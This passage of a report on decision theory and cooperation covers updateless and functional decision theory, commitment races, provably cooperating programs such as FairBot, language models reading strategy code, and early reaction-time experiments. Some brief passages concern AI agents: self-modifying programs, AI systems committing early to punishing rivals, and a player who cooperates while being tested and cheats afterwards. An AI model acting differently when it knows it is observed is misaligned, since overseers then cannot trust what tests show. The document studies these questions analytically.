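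Wei Dai proposed a different theory in August 2009, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code and receives all its memories and observations as input. The program considers every way the world might be, including those its observations rule out, and finds where each one depends on its response to this input. It then gives the response with the best results across all these possible worlds, weighted by how likely they seemed at the start.

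A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $100, but only if she would have handed over the $10 had it landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. An updateless agent therefore pays even after she has seen the coin land heads and knows she will get nothing in return.

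UDT also gives players who roll badly in Hofstadter's telegram lottery a reason to refrain from sending a telegram, which they previously lacked. An updateless player still follows the plan that looked best before the roll.

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time, which can keep an agent from coordinating her own choices. Suppose she presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. At the second press, she must guess which button she pressed first. If she thinks the chance that it was red is above two thirds, red has the higher expected payoff. Dai's revised rule, UDT 1.1, avoids the problem by choosing the whole policy at once.

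Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, written partly for academic philosophers. Its followers ask, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" The hitchhiker who has reached town would reason as follows:

1. The driver based his decision on a prediction of the reasoning I am doing now.
2. If this reasoning ends in "keep the money", he very probably left me in the desert.
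3. If it ends in "pay", he very probably brought me here, and I lose $1,000.
4. The second outcome is much better, so I pay.

She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her reasoning ending differently while the driver's prediction of it stays the same. She doesn't believe that paying sends a signal into the past. Ada can likewise think through "If I defect now, I get 5 instead of 3" and reject it, because if her reasoning led to defection, Ben would probably not have cooperated. Unlike Holton's agent, she doesn't need to avoid the thought.

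### Two ideas in one theory

FDT combines two departures from CDT, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate. One is updatelessness, which means choosing a policy without taking one's observations as given. The other is to count logical links, such as the link between two copies of a program, as well as physical causes. An agent could adopt updatelessness alone:

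| | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker in town | Dilemma with an exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Keeps the money | Defects |
| EDT | Takes one box | Keeps the money | Cooperates |
| CDT made updateless | Takes one box | Pays | Defects |
| FDT | Takes one box | Pays | Cooperates |

The driver examines the woman, so her policy physically causes his prediction, and an updateless agent that follows CDT can take this into account. The twins don't examine each other. Their choices match only because they run the same program, and an agent that counts only physical causes ignores that connection.

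Ada therefore needs less theory to cooperate with a partner who can read her than with one who only thinks like her. Objections to logical links don't affect her reason for cooperating with a partner who can read her.

### The agent that rewrites itself

A follower of CDT who had enough warning would choose to stop following it. Yudkowsky imagines that people in a world full of chocolate-chip cookies have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they can't later reconsider. Defenders of CDT concede that someone with this ability who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should resolve to take one box. That person has no similar reason to resolve never to chew gum, because the resolution wouldn't remove the gene.

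An agent that can edit its own program can make the same change on a larger scale. If it expects to meet the hitchhiker's driver, becoming an agent that pays raises its expected payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so under CDT the edit is worth up to $979,010. Yudkowsky argues that agents following either CDT or EDT would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems.

The class is limited because a follower of CDT edits itself only for the effects of doing so. Suppose it makes the edit at noon on Monday. A driver who examines it on Tuesday responds to the new program, so the edit makes a rescue more likely. A driver who examined it on Sunday has already made his prediction. If the probability that he decided to rescue it is *p*, the edit can't raise *p*, and a promise to pay him would cost an average of $1,000 × *p*. The agent therefore writes a program that pays only drivers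 who examine it after noon on Monday. In Yudkowsky and Soares's summary, an agent following CDT should drop it for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way.

Whether twins cooperate also depends on when the agent was copied. If someone copies it on Tuesday, after Monday's edit, the copy inherits the edit and the two cooperate. If someone copied it on Sunday, both agents make the same edit on Monday for the same reason, but neither edit causes the other. Unless each can later inspect the other's new program, each leaves itself free to defect against the other, and both defect even though their programs are still identical.

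If Ada rewrote herself, she would therefore become reliable only towards partners whose expectations depend on what she is like afterwards. The change would not make her reliable towards a partner who judged her earlier, or towards one who has never examined her but reasons as she does.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if following it means abandoning it. Some defenders of CDT accept that it has this result and don't consider it a flaw. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, prefers to judge acts and characters separately, each by its effects. On his view, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. This is close to Parfit's position, and Ada still has the same problem under it.

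In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz grants for the sake of argument that ideally rational agents could bind themselves, so that their later selves would carry out a plan automatically. Such an agent would take one box without deciding to, and Schwarz doesn't think anyone could rationally decide to take one box. FDT is meant to show that an agent can get the benefit of binding while still deciding at the time.

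### Leaving one's own rule alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a mathematical form to the complaint about CDT. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to modify what that self will do, the agent would not prefer to. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. The paper proves that UDT passes it under certain assumptions, though it describes its results as preliminary sketches.

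A short proof shows that an agent using UDT 1.1 never gains by modifying itself if its payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, such as a robot resoldering its own circuits, there is another policy in which the robot only pretends to solder and afterwards behaves as if it had. Both policies have the same expected value because the outward behaviour is the same. The proof needs the assumption about payoffs because an agent could otherwise be penalized for not modifying itself.

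Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy at once has no later decision to trust. UDT 1.0 works out each response when it needs one, more like a person does. In their main proof for UDT 1.0, the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what they will be. The proof requires much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one response, and the agent must not fall into traps like the one with the two buttons. It must also judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice will be. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

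These results support the claim that an agent can keep to a cooperative policy without precommitting to it, provided the policy was the best one to begin with and the world is fair in the sense the proofs require. They don't imply that the agent will cooperate, because an updateless agent whose best policy was to defect against everyone wouldn't want to modify that policy either.

### Newcomb's Revenge

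Schwarz questions whether it is best to be disposed to take one box. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes here, including followers of FDT. But someone who would take one box in the original problem leaves with $1,000, while someone who would take both leaves with $1,001,000.

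Suppose an agent will face one of the two games, each with a perfect predictor. If the games are equally likely, an agent disposed to take one box in the original game expects $500,500, and one disposed to take both expects $501,000. Taking one box is the better disposition only if the chance of facing the original game is above about 50.03%, so the case for it depends partly on the agent's environment.

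Yudkowsky and Soares had answered this kind of example by claiming that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. The demon in the Revenge game responds to how the agent would behave in a different problem. No decision theory is safe against that, since someone could just as well reward people for following EDT. Schwarz doesn't see why his game is less fair than the original, because both demons reward a disposition.

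In the original game, the agent can get the million by being someone who takes one box in that game, but in the Revenge game, nothing she might do with the boxes in front of her would help. Ben is like the original demon, because he wants to know what Ada will do to him. But some real partners are more like the vengeful one. A gang might recruit only people who would cheat outsiders, and it would then reject Ada for her honesty. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, and seldom reward treachery. That seems right about ordinary life, but it is a claim about how people behave, which no decision theory can establish.

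Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. If someone punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent's choice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends that she take the left box.

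The reasoning is the same as in the hitchhiker case. People who would take the left box even on seeing a bomb almost never see one, so they save $100. Before the prediction, their policy is better for anyone who values her life at less than about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks this advantage can't justify taking the left box once the agent has seen the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should choose the act whose outcome she values most.

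A commenter under his post pointed out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, UDT recommends taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds the bomb, so the agent doesn't have to burn. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, removes the ambiguity by having the predictor predict what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

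Demski's reply, also under MacAskill's post, accepts that the agent burns. He thinks a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that a policy should be judged by how well it does over that whole process. The odds in MacAskill's story are part of the problem, and taking the left box is best by those odds.

Guaranteed Payoffs would rule out paying and cooperating as well as burning. The hitchhiker in town is certain that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000, so the principle requires her to keep the money. It also requires Ada to take the 5 once Ben has cooperated. Someone who thinks both should cooperate needs a different reason for taking the right box in the bomb case. One possible reason is that the hitchhiker and Ada owe something to a person who relied on them, while nobody in the bomb case relied on anybody. But that is a moral reason,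 and FDT was supposed to work without one.

Under FDT, an agent should refuse a threat only if a policy of refusing loses less on average than a policy of giving in. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. The victim should therefore refuse, even after receiving the demand. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the victim should pay.

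In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds even this absurd when the demand is for $1 and the victim will never be in such a position again. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He suggests building an agent that follows CDT but cares about other people, or is too proud to give in to threats. If Ada values Ben's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 6 to her when he cooperates and 5 when he defects, while defecting is worth 5 and 2. She therefore cooperates without a new decision theory. But she also cooperates when Ben is certain to defect, so he can exploit her. To be reliable, she would need some resentment as well as kindness, and either one changes her payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma for her.

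### Commitment races

An agent who follows the policy that looked best before her observations has to choose how early a point to judge it from. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences have a reason to choose the earliest point possible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels before noticing that the other has done so, they crash.

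The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn about each other. An agent that learns its opponent is committed will give way, so each does better to commit before thinking much about the other. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo thinks AI systems have a strong incentive to do this early, when they still understand little.

In one of his examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anybody who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying because they have adopted different, respectable theories of fair bargaining. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and one of them can't use more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution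 gives about 6.7 to the system that could use everything and 3.3 to the other. If each commits to the theory that favours it, they fight because their demands add up to about 11.7 units.

Kokotajlo responds to the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming. He says they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner. He doesn't claim to know how serious the problem is. He recalls that he resolved to become updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

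Demski and colleagues face a related difficulty. An ideal updateless agent starts with sensible beliefs about everything that might happen. A real one has to work out the consequences of its beliefs over time, and its earliest opinions may be almost arbitrary, so it would be strange to let them govern everything it does afterwards. It needs to ignore only the information that its partner's prediction also ignores. In a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if the chance of heads seems to be below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should disregard them. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to conclusions an agent reaches by thinking.

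A good policy for Ada would therefore take into account what she learns about Ben. If she fixes her policy too early, she may be bound to a bad rule, but if she waits until he has cooperated and then decides afresh, she is following CDT again.

### Similar enough?

Ada can use FDT to answer the doubt about her own reasons, but only when Ben's choice depends on her decision procedure. His choice does depend on it if he reads her. If they choose at the same time without any contact, she has to ask whether his procedure is similar enough to hers.

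Suppose Ben is similar to her with probability *s*, in which case his choice will match hers. Otherwise, he cooperates with probability *c*, whatever she does. With the usual payoffs, she should cooperate when 2*s* is greater than (1 − *s*)(1 + *c*). This means *s* must be above one third if a dissimilar Ben always defects, and above one half if he always cooperates, because she then has more to gain by exploiting him.

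That last result means a follower of FDT is not a reliable cooperator in the sense used here. If Ada is sure that Ben will cooperate whatever she is like, she defects and takes the 5. She is hard to exploit, but she cooperates only with people whose cooperation depends on hers.

It is also unclear what would make *s* high or low. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different things if it isn't. He concludes that whether two physical systems run the same algorithm depends on how one interprets them, so FDT gives no definite advice. He adds that most predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, someone could predict fairly well by asking people where they come from. FDT would apparently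 treat that as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for finding out which things depend on a decision procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, FDT. It is hard partly because the agent must imagine a fixed mathematical function giving a different output from the one it actually gives. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they are prepared to derive any contradiction that follows. If Ada reasons like that, she can conclude anything about what Ben would do. Demski answers that other theories face similar problems once the agent is a computer program that can prove things about itself, and that FDT at least confronts them. Even if he is right, Ada still needs a way to find out how similar Ben is to her.

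The case for cooperating is strongest between exact copies. Two AI systems could be exact copies, though humans never are. If the systems had different designers, even a shared decision theory might not be enough for them to cooperate. A comment under Dai's post imagines two people who each build an AI. The AIs will face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer receives whatever his AI earns. If the designers themselves would defect in such a game, each has a reason to install the new decision theory with an added instruction to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each AI would then have to guess whether the other had that instruction. They might not have to guess if they could read each other's code and prove from it what the other would do.

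## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

Suppose Ada and Ben each write a computer program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Ada can't change her mind later, because she has no further move to make. Her program doesn't have to modify itself, because its tendency to cooperate was in the code from the start, where Ben's program can read it.

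### Exact copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the first solution to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee, who wrote in the 1980s. Their program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and called the result a program equilibrium, meaning a pair of programs where neither author would gain by submitting a different one. If Ben submits the copy-checking program, Ada gets 3 by submitting it too, and at most 1 with anything else. She would submit it even if she followed CDT, because Ben's program reads hers and responds to it. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

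The copy-checker is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy, or rewriting it in another programming language, makes the two defect against each other. Cruder text matching can be too lenient. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a particular string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A program could include the string and defect anyway.

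Ada's program could instead run Ben's to see what it does. But if Ben's program also starts by running hers, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever gives an answer.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that reason about each other's code instead of comparing or running it. Their simplest example, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

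The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* calls mutual defection a "circle of suspicion", in which each player might defect because the other might.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. Suppose that, for some statement, arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". Löb showed that arithmetic can then prove the statement itself. This is surprising because one would expect to be able to prove the assumption about any statement.

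Let A be the statement "Ada's FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "Ben's FairBot cooperates". The argument then runs:

1. Ben's code guarantees that if A has a proof, B is true. Ada's code guarantees that if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Suppose the combined statement "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and so does B.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
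4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on what the two programs' code says, so arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

The post about the fair player describes the proof as correct but unsatisfying, and offers a version that is easier to follow. It defines betrayal as defecting against someone despite having a proof that they will cooperate. A fair player now cooperates if she can prove that the other player won't betray her. If Ben is fair and has a proof that Ada will cooperate, he also has a proof that she won't betray him, so he cooperates. He therefore never betrays anyone, and Ada can work this out from his code, so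 she cooperates. This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem, although showing that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent does. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a similar idea for groups whose members each check that the group is trustworthy before they cooperate.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which would cooperate even with DefectBot.

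The second proof needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for this test.

With Ada and Ben's payoffs, the program in each row gets:

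| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy-checker | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-checker | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot here, but it is not a reliable cooperator in this report's sense, because it exploits CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital but doesn't, so one could describe it as cooperating, yet nobody would repay it by infecting their friends. The example works because a virus has no expectations about its host and no claim on anyone's gratitude, so it is less persuasive about a person who cooperates with everybody.

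Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1. More generally, for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. FairBot and PrudentBot also fail to achieve cooperation with some slow-moving variants of FairBot.

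### When the search runs out

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch gave FairBot a limit of *k* characters on the length of the proofs it considers. Two FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small, they find no proof and defect. One might expect them to defect for any *k*, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

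To prove this, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose arithmetic can prove that, for every large enough *k*, the programs cooperate if there is a proof within the length limit that they do. Then arithmetic can also prove that they cooperate for every *k* above some threshold. The limit may grow much more slowly than *k*, as long as it grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. The result covers a wide range of programs that cooperate when they find such a proof, however the programs are written.

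Searching all possible proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue that a program can try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. But the program can't recognise that a partner will cooperate if the partner's code is too tangled to analyse.

They also studied a more lenient program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. With a large limit, two lenient programs defect against each other, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot. The reasoning is the same as for two FairBots, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists and they find it. With a limit of ten characters, the lenient program can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates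 with DefectBot.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit the lenient program but couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for any limit on proof length, using a specific system of arithmetic. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must be the one that defects, which gives it 5 and the lenient program 0.

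So FairBot isn't perfectly reliable either. It can defect against a partner that does cooperate, if it has no proof that the partner will.

### Which doubts a program can have

Only one of Ada's two doubts has a counterpart in FairBot. When FairBot finds no proof that its partner will cooperate, its position is something like that of a person who doubts her partner, and it defects. FairBot has no counterpart to the thought that 5 is more than 3, because its code doesn't mention the payoffs.

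Ada could have had that thought while writing the program. But a program that acted on it would be a different program, and Ben's program would defect after reading it. FairBot therefore has the automatic skip that Holton's method seemed to require of an agent for whom thinking takes no effort, and nobody had to add it to an agent that lacked it. This depends on Ada's program not changing after Ben's program reads it. If it could rewrite itself afterwards, Ben's program would have to prove what the rewritten version would do.

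Ben's program may also fail to cooperate with a partner that cooperates only because its search for a reason to defect fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is the lenient program. Against FairBot, this program finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove, within its own limit of *k* characters, that a search of the same length fails. Whether FairBot can do this is an open question.

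A proof that a program's search has failed can't always fit within the limit on that search. Consider a program that looks for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would have proved something false. So it defects. If a proof that its search had failed always fitted within the limit, the program would have a proof that it defects, which contradicts the failure of its search.

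### Starting with a small chance of cooperating

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be difficult or impossible. They study programs that simulate their opponents instead of proving things about them. Their work builds on a 2019 design by Caspar Oesterheld. His version of FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

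The small chance prevents the endless chain of simulations. When two of these programs meet, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so there are about twenty runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, although neither started with any evidence about the other. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so it averages 0.95 against DefectBot instead of 1. DefectBot averages only 1.2 against it, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

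Whether a program can be exploited depends on how it uses its small chance of cooperating. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. If two NicerBots predict each other accurately, both must be certain to cooperate, because otherwise each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other. But if Ben's NicerBot adds 5 percentage points, Ada can cooperate 95% of the time and it will still always cooperate, which gives her 3.1 on average instead of 3. Against Oesterheld's program, the same strategy would give her about 2.96.

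The post proposes replacements for NicerBot that use an accurate prediction of the opponent, including what the opponent predicts. A commenter objects that real agents would have to make these predictions themselves and prove that the other player was following the same scheme. If they can prove that, the commenter argues, they might as well use the proof to cooperate.

Simulation gets harder with more players. If each program simulates two others, new simulations usually start faster than the small chance of stopping at each step can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared sequence, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing code can.

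### Seeing only how similar the other is

Partners rarely have access to each other's full code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, consider agents that see a single number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. This is a version of Hofstadter's superrationality in which the players have some evidence of how alike they are.

In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference between the two thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1, is no higher than their own threshold. If Ada and Ben both choose 1, they always cooperate. If Ada lowers hers to 0.9, she defects 20% of the time, but the difference between their thresholds also makes Ben defect 10% of the time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 in this version of the game, and defecting adds only 1, so Ada's average payoff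 falls from 3 to 2.9.

Their main theorem shows that any outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the other were trying to minimize their payoff. A single number can therefore support the same outcomes as full access to the code, including very unequal ones. A second theorem, however, shows that in symmetric games like the one above, the best equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs if the measure treats them alike and meets some other natural conditions.

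The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. The networks played a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could cooperate to different degrees. Each received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of these 28 runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

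The first group failed because cooperating with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other player does it too. Gauthier's agents had the same problem when they chose their dispositions at the same time. The training got the networks past this problem but didn't make them cooperate reliably. They cooperated almost fully at first, then partly unlearned this as they adapted to each other.

Duclaux and colleagues used simulations with eight programs to measure how much information programs need about each other to cooperate. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, cooperation appeared abruptly once the available information removed 48% of the uncertainty about which program they faced. At 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. The threshold was 14% for programs that required 50%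 confidence, while programs that required certainty needed complete information. These figures assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. If such proofs do fit, programs still cooperate fully at high levels of information, but there is no single threshold.

### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% when all the names were meaningless. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

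If Ben could read Ada's policy with 88% accuracy, he would be well above the two-thirds threshold at which she benefits from returning his cooperation. But the test was easier than his task, because the strategies came from a public library rather than from someone trying to fool the reader, and none of the programs read its opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first of ten matches. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could cooperate by responding to earlier moves, and the results are weak evidence of what code reading would achieve in a single round. In simulated evolution, a population could settle on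 either programs by models told to avoid deception or programs by models told to use it.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's code in response to the other's. Their method worked in several coordination games and a foraging task, where the main difficulty is matching the other player rather than resisting a temptation to cheat.

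*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. The strategies took turns deciding whether to share a sum of money equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied the one whose turn it was. The highest-scoring strategy shared if and only if the other would share with it. It shared with its own copy and with every other strategy except the one that always kept everything, which came last. The strategy that always shared came second to last, because three of the conditional strategies kept everything when playing against it.

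When the winning strategy meets its copy, its text, like FairBot's definition, is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Claude settled on sharing without a proof. A model that relies on judgement can misread a cooperative strategy as hostile, and Glass sees such misreadings as taking the place of the failed proof search. The model applying a strategy gained nothing by departing from it, so the experiment tested whether readable strategies can support cooperation, not whether a model would stick to its own strategy when breaking it brought a higher payoff.

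### Agents that cannot show their code

Barasz and colleagues warn that people's ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to what their programs do. Still, some of the requirements for cooperation don't depend on code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Ben has this problem if Ada always knows when he is testing her, because she can cooperate then and cheat him later.

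Partial information about others can be enough if it concerns their disposition to cooperate, as it did for Gauthier's translucent people. Critch and colleagues suggest that two companies could get such information by inspecting each other's rules, staff and culture. If each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, a signed statement that both will cooperate could be self-fulfilling, even with no penalty for breaking it. The same inspection might lead both companies to defect if they have the more lenient policy of cooperating until they expect a betrayal.

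Proving that a search will fail is difficult, which also suggests, though only by analogy, how Ada can make her cooperation easier to predict. She can cooperate whenever she is satisfied that Ben will. He then only has to check that she follows this rule and that she can tell what he is going to do. If she instead cooperates unless she thinks of a good reason not to, he has to predict that she won't think of one.

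## Unreflective cooperation in people, from 2012

If Ada cooperates unless she thinks of a good reason not to, Ben can predict her more easily when she seldom thinks about whether to cooperate. Hofstadter suspected in 1983 that slow thinkers might cooperate better than sharp ones. Since 2012, psychologists and economists have tested thousands of people to check a related claim that people cooperate more when they have less time to think.

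### Ten seconds to decide

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published the best-known experiments in 2012. They used a public goods game, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players. In the laboratory version, four strangers each receive $4 and privately decide how much to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally, so every dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to each of the four players, including her. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others contribute theirs, she leaves with $10 and they leave with $6.

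Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds. One experiment recruited people online and another used students in a laboratory. In both experiments, among participants who followed the time rules, those who had to decide quickly contributed more. For the students, the difference was about 15% of the $4.

Rand and his colleagues explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, because they meet again and have reputations to protect. They form a habit of cooperating and bring it to the laboratory, where it costs them money. With time to think, some notice that this game is different. People whose daily lives have rewarded selfishness should have selfish habits. But under the hypothesis, deliberation favours self-interest in everybody, so hurrying people should raise the average contribution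 in a one-shot game.

### The same experiment in 21 laboratories

In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the student experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Rand advised on the design, and every laboratory registered its plan in advance.

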